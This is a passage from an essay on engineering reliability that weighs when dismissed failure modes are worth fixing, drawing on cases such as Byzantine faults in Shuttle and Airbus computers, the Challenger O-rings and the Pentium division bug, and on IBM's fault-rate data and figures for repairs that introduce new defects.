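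Some mistakes make an estimate badly wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb produced 15. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for heat from radioactivity. The Castle Bravo designers could have found their mistake by checking their model more carefully, but Kelvin could not have found his, because nobody had yet discovered that radioactivity produces heat.

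### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth, for example by creating strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the risk from strange matter was less than two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their calculation had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

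The safety case turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Earth. But even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, observers would only find themselves on planets that had survived, so the Earth's survival doesn't show that the collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

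People also worried that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would create a black hole. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which would still apply if the previous ones failed. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that charged ones were harmless. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Their paper gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave one of less than 1 in 10^40 at a conference.

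Ord and colleagues approved of the layered arguments but did not think they settled the matter. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability that the collider would destroy the planet would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody knew this chance, but thought it too bold to assume it was that low without an argument. They asked for more analysis but did not claim that a disaster was likely.

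### Does doubt make a failure likely?

The weakness of this reasoning is that P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, may be extremely small. A flawed argument for safety doesn't make the collider dangerous. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the scientist's original estimate of one in a billion would hardly change. Tegmark and Bostrom even arrived at a tighter upper limit after correcting for the gap they had found, at less than one in a trillion per year.

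Ord and colleagues considered the objection that a mistake could just as easily mean the risk is lower. They replied that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. They are right about the direction, but their reply doesn't show whether the correction is large enough to matter.

They also considered whether their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that nobody knows how it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous. They accepted that some tiny probabilities are reliable, citing Yudkowsky's remark that otherwise nobody could run a lottery.

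The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects more generally to giving a claim a significant probability without evidence. Some defenders of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, argue that even a 1% chance of a hugely valuable future is enough to support their conclusion. Thorstad replies that anyone can invent claims with high stakes. His example is that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would give a probability below 1 in 10^100. Countless such claims are possible, and they can't all have a 1% chance of being true because most of them contradict one another. He therefore thinks a strong claim should start with a tiny probability, and its supporters need evidence to raise it.

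Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that the 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works. He also thought the carols were far less credible than the claims he was defending. So both accept that some claims are too implausible to count, but they disagree about which ones.

Much the same objection applies to engineering, though Thorstad wasn't writing about it. An engineer could list 10,000 bizarre ways for a probe to fail. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening during the mission, the average probe would suffer ten of these failures. Probes don't fail nearly that often, so most items on the list must be much less likely than one in a thousand. Engineers therefore can't justify fixing one of them just by saying that nobody has ruled it out.

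But a flaw that engineers have already found differs from the carols because nobody has to imagine a new kind of failure. The programmer of the space probe knows which code would crash and exactly what would trigger it, so the only uncertainty is whether the trigger will occur.

### What each side has to show

Ord and colleagues want an argument before anyone assumes that P(X|not A) is low, whereas Thorstad would want evidence for assuming that it is high. Neither default helps an engineer much in deciding about a particular flaw. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, points out that because doing nothing is also a choice, people often have to work with rough expert estimates.

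Engineers who want to leave a flaw alone should be able to explain what prevents the failure, because a record without failures is not enough unless it is about as long as the system's total exposure. They should also say what would happen if their explanation were wrong. Giddings and Mangano addressed that possibility by adding arguments that did not depend on the first, and the designers of Sizewell B addressed it by adding a second way to shut down the reactor. Engineers who want to fix the flaw should be able to describe how the failure could happen and why it is more credible than the thousands of others someone could imagine.

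Corrupted memory could trigger the planets bug without any real alignment, and the risk depends on how the memory is corrupted. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something corrupts the stored positions during the mission. If the corruption replaces them with random angles, the chance that all seven fall within the same degree of a circle is about 1 in 2 × 10^15, and the programmer can ignore the bug. But if it sets every angle to zero, the stored positions will line up perfectly, and the risk of a crash will be one in a thousand, however good the astronomers' calculations were.

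## How often have failures dismissed as impossible turned up in service?

Nobody knows how often this has happened, because engineers seldom count the failures they dismiss. But in several well-documented cases, a failure that experts had thought impossible or too unlikely to matter occurred in service. Some of these experts had relied on a false premise, and others had underestimated how much people would use the system or treated linked failures as independent. In one case, managers took damage as evidence of a safety margin.

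### Faults that look different to different observers

Engineers who can't trust a single computer often install three and follow the majority. This works if a faulty computer sends the same wrong answer to everyone. But two healthy computers can disagree about whether to open a valve because their sensors give slightly different readings. If the faulty third computer then sends "open" to the one that voted "open" and "shut" to the one that voted "shut", each healthy computer counts two votes to one for its own answer, and they do opposite things.

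Driscoll and his colleagues define a *Byzantine fault* as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In their story, generals surrounding a city can communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

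With only two lieutenants, a single traitor can defeat any method. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander did send two different orders, the second lieutenant has to retreat for the same reason, so two loyal lieutenants do different things.

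Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, and then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

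Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating n computers that fail in arbitrary ways takes at least 3n + 1 computers in total. The number of messages grows much faster. With their method, four computers need 9 messages to agree on a single value despite one fault, and seven need 156 despite two. Unforgeable signed messages would remove the need for so many computers. Lamport and colleagues also proved that approximate agreement is just as hard as exact agreement, so settling for it would not reduce the number needed.

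### Why engineers doubted the problem

The German research group RVS suggests that practitioners were slow to take Byzantine faults seriously partly because the solutions used so much computing power. It adds that a solution within practical resource limits is unlikely to be complete, so engineers have to work out which parts of the problem they can ignore. RVS makes a reasonable argument about limited resources while accepting that the faults exist.

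Driscoll, Hall and colleagues wrote *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004) to dispel a common belief among engineers that the Byzantine Generals problem was a myth. They thought the human characters in earlier papers might have encouraged this belief. Lamport had presented the problem as a story because he thought that was the best way to interest people in it. He had noticed that another problem, about philosophers sitting round a table, received more attention than it deserved.

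Damaged hardware can cause a Byzantine fault without any malicious intent. Digital circuits use a low voltage for 0 and a high voltage for 1, but a damaged part can produce a voltage in between. One receiver may then read a 0 where another reads a 1, because they differ slightly in manufacture, temperature or power supply.

Timing errors can have the same effect. NASA's *Test Stories* describes an experiment on TTP/C, a communication system developed for cars with electronic controls. Researchers bombarded one of its chips with heavy ions, which sometimes made it send messages slightly too early. Chips with slightly fast clocks accepted these messages and chips with slower clocks rejected them. The system then stopped the two groups from communicating with each other. Over many thousands of runs, this caused several complete system failures. Because the radiation was artificial, the experiment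 didn't show how often such failures would happen on the road.

According to RVS, Driscoll and his colleagues reported a series of in-service Byzantine incidents in the digital controls of a major type of airliner that almost grounded the whole type.

### The Space Shuttle on 13 May 2008

The Space Shuttle had four main control computers, which compared their results. On 13 May 2008, technicians were loading fuel into the shuttle *Discovery* for mission STS-124. At 12:12 GMT, computer 4 disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 disagreed with all the others. While engineers were looking for the cause, the remaining two computers also began to disagree, so no two of the four agreed.

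All four computers were working correctly. The fault was a cracked diode in a separate box that sent them data along a shared cable. A diode normally lets current flow in only one direction, but this crack ran across the current's path and left a narrow gap between two conductors. A capacitor has roughly the same structure, so the broken diode behaved like one.

As a result, some bits in the box's messages were too weak. Computer 4 probably had the least sensitive receiver, so it was the first to miss them. The bits became weaker as the crack widened, and computer 2 began to miss some too. Each computer then had a different set of correctly received messages, and worked correctly from that set. Driscoll notes that the box repeated the bad messages 25 times a second.

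In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers look for dangerous faults by listing the ways each part can fail and working out what would follow. Driscoll asks how many of these analyses consider a diode turning into a capacitor. But the Shuttle's designers didn't need to foresee the crack that caused this. NASA explains that they had a category for errors that only some computers could detect, and had written software to handle them. Four computers were enough to survive the fault, but that software was wrong.

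The same weakness had already appeared in a laboratory more than 25 years earlier. A technician had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data cable. Signals reflected from them, and the four computers split two against two because each pair received different data. An engineer who had fixed only the resistors would have learned nothing about the diode, because the two parts have little in common. Driscoll concludes that designers have to build systems that tolerate Byzantine faults in general. These two failures are the best support in the failure records for Yudkowsky's claim that an odd failure can reveal a broken design.

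Engineers replaced the faulty box (NASASpaceflight, *STS-124*, 2008), and *Discovery* launched on 31 May 2008. This was only a patch, because another damaged part could have divided the computers in the same way. NASA says the event came closer to disaster than the one in the laboratory. The Shuttle was on the ground at the time, but Driscoll thinks switching to its separate backup computer probably wouldn't have helped in flight.

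### Three computers and one cause

On 14 June 2020, an Airbus A330 landed on a wet runway in Taipei and lost all three primary flight control computers within seconds. Each computer had two channels that separately calculated how far the rudder should move, and it shut down if their answers differed too much. The channels took their readings at slightly different moments. According to the Taiwanese investigators' findings in AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021), the pilot was moving the pedals just as the computers switched to their ground settings, and the gap between readings made the first computer's answers differ by more than the limit. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, whose channels were also badly out of sync, and they shut down too.

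The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked manually and stopped 30 feet from the end of the runway. Technicians later tested the first computer and found nothing wrong with it.

Like the software versions that Knight and Leveson tested, the three computers didn't fail independently, because the same pedal movement and landing affected all of them. Airbus had no earlier report of a triple failure at touchdown in 44.3 million flight hours and 8.7 million flights. Showing that the failure would happen less than once in a billion hours would require a record more than 20 times as long.

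Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that Lamport's solution would have prevented the incident. Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, complains that the recommended fixes would reduce the chance of a repeat by an amount nobody could measure, without fixing the underlying problem. That is easier to do early in a design. Driscoll and his colleagues gave the Boeing 777's cockpit system full protection against Byzantine faults, but the designers of the plane's flight controls learned of the problem too late. They didn't have enough spare network capacity for a full exchange of messages, so they used a method similar to signed messages, though its protection is harder to prove.

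Daniels found what appears to be another variant of the Byzantine Generals problem in an Airbus A320. The aircraft's two engine controllers took information from different landing gear units (Daniels, 2023, *Another instance of the Byzantine Generals problem?*). When the pilots abandoned a landing, one engine's thrust reverser stayed open, and the aircraft veered left and took off just before the edge of the runway. Daniels wrote that such failures are rare but "seem to keep happening" (2024, *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*).

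After accidents, people also mistakenly treat related failures as independent. When an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart in 2010, debris damaged the wing, fuel tanks, hydraulics, brakes and electrical supply. A pilots' representative said the chance of all that going wrong was probably one in 100 million. But the debris caused nearly all of these failures, so their combined probability depended mainly on how often engines break apart. Driscoll counts more than half a dozen similar incidents before that one.

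### Circuits that cannot decide

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores a single 0 or 1. If its input changes just as the flip-flop reads it, the output can hover between the two values. Engineers call this *metastability*. It can happen whenever a computer receives a signal from something that doesn't share its clock, such as a keyboard.

The textbook solution was to pass the signal through an extra flip-flop, called a synchroniser, and assume that the flip-flop would settle within a fixed time. Chaney and Molnar (1973) explained in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* that no fixed time is long enough to guarantee this. They photographed flip-flops hovering between values or swinging back and forth before settling. Participants at a workshop the year before had learned that computers from several manufacturers were failing at significant rates because parts with separate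 clocks communicated unreliably.

Molnar had run into the problem in 1963 while designing the LINC, a computer for biology laboratories. If an outside signal arrived at the wrong moment, the computer could jump to the wrong instruction, and this still happened occasionally after his team added a synchroniser. In his 1992 talk *Metastability Lecture*, Molnar recalled that journals rejected the team's papers. Circuit designers thought the effect was obvious and unimportant, while system designers thought it was impossible because flip-flops dealt only with zeros and ones. One reviewer concluded that the problem didn't exist because every expert would know about something so important, and he was an expert who had never heard of it.

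There was already a short argument that the effect had to exist. Some inputs make a flip-flop settle at 0 and others make it settle at 1, so if you gradually change one into the other, at some point in between the flip-flop must settle at neither. Many engineers replied that this didn't apply to a device with only two stable states. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 1976) answered with a mathematical treatment, but a journal rejected it because the engineers who reviewed it couldn't follow the mathematics. Lamport adds that people had understood the problem in the 1950s and then forgotten it. According to Cox, in *Beware of Parameter Variability in Clock Domain Crossings*, most engineers either hadn't heard of the effect or didn't believe in it when Chaney first photographed a hovering flip-flop in 1965.

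The system designers were wrong because their premise was false. But the circuit designers who asked "so what" had a better point than it seems, because nobody can remove this fault completely. Engineers can only make it rarer by waiting longer, and they can calculate how much rarer. The usual formula for the average time between failures is:

average time between failures = e^(t/τ) / (T0 × f_clock × f_data)

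Here t is how long the circuit waits, τ measures how quickly the flip-flop settles, T0 measures how easily it gets stuck, and the two frequencies are how often the clock ticks and how often the input changes. Suppose τ is 0.5 nanoseconds, T0 is 0.1 nanoseconds, the clock ticks 100 million times a second and the input changes a million times a second. The circuit fails about every 13 hours if it waits one tick, or 10 nanoseconds, and about once in 750,000 years if it waits two.

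*Characterization and Scaling of MOS Flip Flop Performance in Synchronizer Applications* (Chaney and Rosenberger, 1979) measured the values needed for such estimates in three circuits. Once engineers could measure these values, they had a sound reason to leave a known fault in place. But they still had to allow for the number of devices in use, since a million devices that each fail once in 750,000 years will produce a failure about every nine months.

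### Intel and IBM count divisions

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was calculating the reciprocals of large prime numbers when he found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The processor used a table to work out each digit of the answer, and five of the table's entries were missing. Intel had already found the fault in its own tests and planned to correct later chips, but hadn't told customers.

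Intel estimated that one in 9 billion random divisions would give an inaccurate answer. It assumed that a typical spreadsheet user performed about 1,000 divisions a day, and so would see an error about once in 27,000 years. IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day and an error in one of every 100 million, which worked out to an error once in 24 days, and it stopped selling computers with the chip. IBM made processors that competed with Intel's, so it had a motive to choose alarming assumptions.

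The companies' estimates differed by a factor of 90 for the error rate and 4,200 for the number of divisions, so most of the gap came from how much dividing they assumed users did. Intel was probably closer on that for an ordinary user, but it wrongly assumed that the numbers being divided were random. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, showed that numbers just below a whole number caused errors unusually often, as in 4.999999 divided by 14.999999. Spreadsheets produce many such numbers through rounding.

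Intel's estimate was also for a single user. At one error per user every 27,000 years, a million users would encounter about 37 errors a year. Some customers were also far from typical, including Nicely, whose research depended on enormous numbers of accurate divisions.

At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. In December it offered a replacement to anyone who asked and set aside $475 million for this. Intel may well have been right that most people would never notice the bug. Its larger mistake was to think that this would satisfy customers who had paid for a processor that divided correctly.

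### Reading damage as a safety margin

The Space Shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Under the design, the gas should not have damaged the rings at all, but engineers sometimes found that it had eaten into the rings of used boosters. NASA kept flying the shuttle anyway. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, gas burned through a joint on the shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven people on board died.

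Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, explained NASA's reasoning in an appendix to its report. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage were three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. He argued that the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers expected no cracks. Likewise, the damage to the ring was evidence that NASA didn't understand the joint.

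NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25.

*Challenger*'s last launch was the Shuttle program's 25th flight. The 24 successes before it couldn't have shown who was right, since even with a 1-in-100 risk of disaster per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would be safe. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

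The second O-ring in each joint was supposed to hold if the first one failed, but cold made both stiffer. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. Managers overruled them. When discussing whether cold mattered, the managers had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 flights at 66°F or above.

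The O-ring failure was less exotic than the others. Engineers had seen the damage for years and some had predicted what it would do, so managers didn't have to imagine anything unusual to take it seriously.

### Processors that give wrong answers without warning

Experience in large data centres has shown that a processor can pass its factory tests and still miscalculate without failing in any obvious way. Programmers normally assume that this does not happen, more because few people questioned the assumption than because they had considered the possibility and dismissed it.

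*Cores That Don't Count* (2021), by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few faulty cores in every several thousand machines. These cores, which are separate calculating units within a processor, sometimes gave wrong answers without any error message. One encrypted data incorrectly but made the matching mistake when decrypting it, so a test on that core alone would have found nothing wrong. Any other core that tried to decrypt the data got nonsense.

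*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar fault at Facebook, now Meta. Files were disappearing during decompression, and engineers traced this to a core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The software therefore treated the affected files as empty and skipped them. Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, or roughly one in a thousand. Wang and colleagues (2023) found a lower rate, about 3.6 in 10,000, among more than a million processors at Alibaba.

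*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma et al., 2025) later compared faulty machines with healthy ones to see how such errors affect the training of AI models. Most of the errors were small, but they could change a model's final weights and sometimes visibly disrupted training.

At these rates, someone with one laptop can reasonably assume that its processor works, but a company with a million processors should expect several hundred faulty ones. Scale matters for cars too. *How Often Will Random Faults Kill Someone?* (2014) estimates that an electronic component suffers a potentially dangerous temporary fault 0.2 to 2 times per million hours. A driver might never see one, but a million cars driven for an hour a day would have 0.2 to 2 a day for each such component. The essay therefore recommends backup hardware that can cope with any single fault, rather than arguments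 about whether a particular fault is "realistic". Most of these potentially dangerous faults don't cause accidents, however.

### What case histories leave out

All these cases are famous because the failure happened. They show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often, because a dismissed failure that never happens gives nobody anything to investigate. Looking only at dismissals that proved wrong makes dismissing a failure seem more dangerous than it is. A similar selection hid the danger of cold weather when engineers looked only at damaged O-rings, though in that case it made the risk seem smaller.

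Driscoll quotes C. Michael Holloway of NASA, who concluded from studying accidents that they almost always result from "incorrect estimates of the likelihood of one or more things". That may be true, but accidents alone don't show how often such estimates are wrong. If engineers dismiss 10,000 possible failures and ten of them cause accidents, all ten accidents will have followed a wrong estimate, even though 99.9% of the estimates were right.

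Some real failures are missing from the record. Driscoll thinks this is mainly because engineers feel a once-in-a-lifetime fault isn't worth reporting. They also have little time to write, and few journals want a one- or two-page paper about a single fault. Repair staff see more failures than designers do, but they see symptoms rather than causes and seldom publish. Companies have obvious reasons to keep quiet. Even a published failure can go unrecognised. Driscoll's colleague Brendan Hall found a report that described an earlier Byzantine failure in an A330 without identifying it as Byzantine.

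The published cases leave out correct dismissals and some of the failures that would show other dismissals were wrong. The correct dismissals probably far outnumber the missing failures, since engineers can imagine far more failures than their systems ever suffer, but nobody has counted either.

Correct dismissals are easiest to find where someone wrote down the reasoning. During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report. Governments have since exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere. As with the colliders, survival is weak evidence by itself, but the physicists had also explained what would prevent the disaster, unlike the reviewer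 who rejected Molnar's paper.

The 2008 Shuttle investigation included a smaller example. A fault in the data cable itself might have forced NASA to move *Discovery* off the launch pad. NASASpaceflight's *ISS is GO for STS-124 pending Soyuz latest* (2008) reported that engineers were optimistic that the cable wasn't faulty, and they were right.

To measure how often dismissed failures occur in service, researchers would need a list of them that engineers made before anyone knew the results. Some organisations already have material for this list, such as the defects that NASA projects defer and the failures that analysts mark "not credible". For each one, researchers would have to record the engineers' reason for dismissing it and their estimate of its likelihood, then count the hours of use across every copy of the system. They would also have to look for failures that nobody had recognised,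 including in units that technicians returned to service after finding no fault. Researchers would need to count dismissals based on a calculation separately from those based on never having seen the failure, because there is little reason to expect the two kinds to have the same error rate.

If researchers followed 300 similar but independent dismissals and none of the failures happened, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 such failures would happen over the same amount of use. That might reassure the makers of a word processor, but if a space probe's engineers had dismissed 300 failures of their own, the same result would still allow for about three of them to happen during the mission.

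## What does it cost to fix every flaw?

Engineers who have dismissed 300 possible failures, and can't tell which might happen, could fix all 300. That would take time, and some repairs would go wrong. Whether the repairs made the system safer would depend on how many failures rare faults cause and how often programmers add a new fault while removing an old one.

### Most faults hardly ever cause a failure

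In the early 1980s, IBM's customers could install the company's fixes for software faults immediately or wait until a fault caused trouble. Installing a fix took effort, and the fix could contain mistakes of its own. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of which policy was better.

Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, report that Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each one to its origin. He treated failures as random events, with each fault causing them at its own rate, and estimated how many faults had each rate. These are the averages for the nine products:

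| Average time between failures caused by one fault (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In a program with 1,000 faults, 334 would each cause one failure every 5,000 years, together causing about 0.07 failures per year of use. The four faults that cause failures most often would together cause about 2.5. Repairing those four would therefore prevent almost 40 times as many failures as repairing the 334. The pattern hardly varied between products, and the faults that cause failures least often made up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the total in every one.

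Adams concluded that installing fixes early helped mostly by removing a small number of frequent faults, which users discover soon after release. Once a program had accumulated hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off leaving most newly found faults alone until they caused a problem. *Software Metrics Programs*, a guide to measuring software quality, estimates that a failure from the rarest class probably happened once, to one user among many thousands, over several years.

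The guide also describes a large telecommunications system in which about 80% of the faults found before release were in modules that showed no faults after release. The testers may have done their job well, or customers may rarely have used those modules. Either way, the number of faults found in software is a poor predictor of how often it will fail.

Adams's data are more than 40 years old, and few people have repeated the exercise. Martyn (2021), writing on a mailing list about system safety, called Adams's analysis the only one they had seen of how often software defects cause visible errors in use. Newer research has mostly looked at where faults are and how long they last. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) found that the average version of the open-source programs it covered contained between 3 and 10 identified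 faults at once. The faults were concentrated in 16–17% of the modules, and many stayed in the code for months or years. Evidently, developers release and people use working software that still contains known kinds of mistakes.

Adams's figures are the best evidence against fixing everything, but they are for a single installation. If 10,000 customers run the program, its 334 rarest faults will together cause about 670 failures a year. The four most frequent faults will cause about 25,000, so a company that wants fewer failures should still fix those first. A company that can't tolerate even one failure of a particular kind also needs to know about the 670 caused by the rare faults.

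The figures also give equal weight to a failure that spoils a printout and one that destroys a customer's records, so they don't show that rare faults do less damage. The rates come from ordinary use, whereas an attacker can choose an input that triggers a rare fault on the first day. The 27-year-old OpenBSD crash would probably have belonged in Adams's rarest class until someone looked for it.

IBM still supports installing fixes early. It offers customers *zOS Preventive Maintenance Strategy*, a paper about servicing its mainframe operating system, on a page it last modified in January 2026.

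### Testing finds fewer faults as it goes on

Littlewood and Strigini give an example of how the effort grows. Engineers were testing a command and control system and repairing it after each failure. A statistical model then estimated how long the system would run, on average, before it failed again:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Expected time to next failure | Testing time ÷ expected time |
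|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite as dramatic evidence Adams's finding that a third of faults each caused one failure per 5,000 years.

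Some engineers try to test every path through a program, which makes them as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. Others choose tests at random, in proportion to how often people will use the program in each way. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that the second approach is about 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures. A team that searches for exotic failures gives up most of this advantage.

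But the programmer found the planets bug by reading the code, so the long search in Littlewood and Strigini's table has no bearing on how much work it would take to remove. Diminishing returns are a good reason to eventually stop looking for theoretical flaws, but a much weaker reason to leave a known one in place. The programmer still has to write and test the repair.

### Some repairs add faults

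*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about software maintenance, quotes an estimate by software quality researcher Capers Jones that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. The figure has exceeded 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined repairs to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a mature commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled repairs to released software were incorrect and affected users. These figures may be higher than Jones's partly because a repair that leaves some of the original fault in place is incorrect even if it adds no new fault. Concurrency bugs, in which tasks running at the same time interfere with one another, were the hardest to repair, and 39% of the repairs to them were incorrect. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have contributed, since programmers who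 had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect repairs.

Fixing one flaw can introduce another. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe cases in which a change broke something that used to work, and the repair broke something else.

Combining Jones's estimate with Adams's table shows how fixing every fault could make a program worse. Suppose programmers repair the 616 rarest of 1,000 faults, which prevents about 0.25 failures per year of use. If 7% of the repairs add a new fault, they will add about 43. The faults in Adams's table caused an average of 0.0084 failures a year each, so 43 typical faults would cause about 0.36, and the program would fail slightly more often than before. The repairs would reduce failures only if fewer than about 4.7% of them added a fault.

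The number of repairs is a bad measure of progress because the same programmers could repair the 14 most frequent faults, prevent about 4.5 failures a year, and expect to add only one new fault.

The result for the rare faults assumes that the faults introduced by repairs are typical. Good testing after each repair would catch the frequent ones before release, and then the 616 repairs might be worth making. But new code could be worse than average, since nobody has used it yet. Jones's 7% is an average over many programs, so a careful team working on a small one may do much better.

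### A recent repair is the most dangerous kind

Littlewood and Strigini warn that in a safety-critical system there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the chance of failure. Fixing a fault that might have caused one failure in 5,000 years could introduce another that causes a failure every day. Engineers can rule this out only by running the repaired system for a long time and seeing no failure caused by the repair. The failure-free hours from before the change are less reassuring than they were, because they came from a slightly different program.

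Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, are less worried. They calculate the worst failure rate that a program could have after a given amount of use, if engineers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes λ failures per hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of staying hidden for t hours. The failure rate to expect from that fault afterwards is therefore:

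λ × e^(−λt)

This is small when λ is large, because engineers have almost certainly found the fault by then. It is also small when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/t, and substituting that value gives 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. A program that began with N faults therefore has a failure rate of at most:

N / (e × t)

If a program starts with 100 faults, then after 100,000 hours of running it should fail no more than about once every 2,700 hours on average. The engineers don't need to know how often any of the faults causes a failure.

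If a repair introduces a fault, the hours for that fault are counted from the time of the repair. If programmers made a bad fix halfway through the 100,000 hours, the new fault's worst case is twice that of the fault it replaced, which raises the limit for the whole program by only 1%. Bishop and Bloomfield conclude that faulty corrections matter little in the long run.

By the same formula, a new fault from a repair that programmers made an hour ago could cause a failure every 2.7 hours, a rate 1,000 times the limit for all 100 original faults together. Even after allowing for the 93% chance that the repair added no fault, its worst case is 70 times that limit. Another 1,000 hours of running would bring it down to about 7% of the limit for the original faults.

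These are limits rather than estimates, and most bad fixes will be much milder. The calculation also assumes that engineers notice every failure and that the program's inputs stay similar over time. But it suggests that timing should matter a lot in deciding what to do about the planets bug. A programmer who finds it two years before launch has time to fix it and test the result thoroughly, but the day before launch, an Operations Note is probably safer.

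### One design fix may replace many patches

Cobb and Mills used the problem of bad fixes to argue for better design. They thought that programmers who repair one part at a time produce "local correctness and global incorrectness", because each change fixes one part but upsets how the parts fit together. They wrote that most of the failures Adams examined came from attempts to fix other failures. That claim is second-hand, and Cobb and Mills were promoting a method meant to replace this kind of repair work, so it needs more support than they give.

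Their method, Cleanroom engineering, requires programmers to specify exactly what each part of a program should do and then argue logically that the code does it, before anyone runs it. They report that two to five corrections per thousand lines of code remained after this step, compared with 10 to 30 after ordinary testing of each part. Programmers applied some of the same ideas to the 63,000 lines of software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter. Millions of people had used the typewriter over more than six years without reporting a software failure.

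Cobb and Mills chose these projects to show the method at its best, and a typewriter has few functions. Another of their examples, a research project of 12,000 lines, still had 36 failures during its final tests. But their results make it plausible that preventing faults can be cheaper than removing them.

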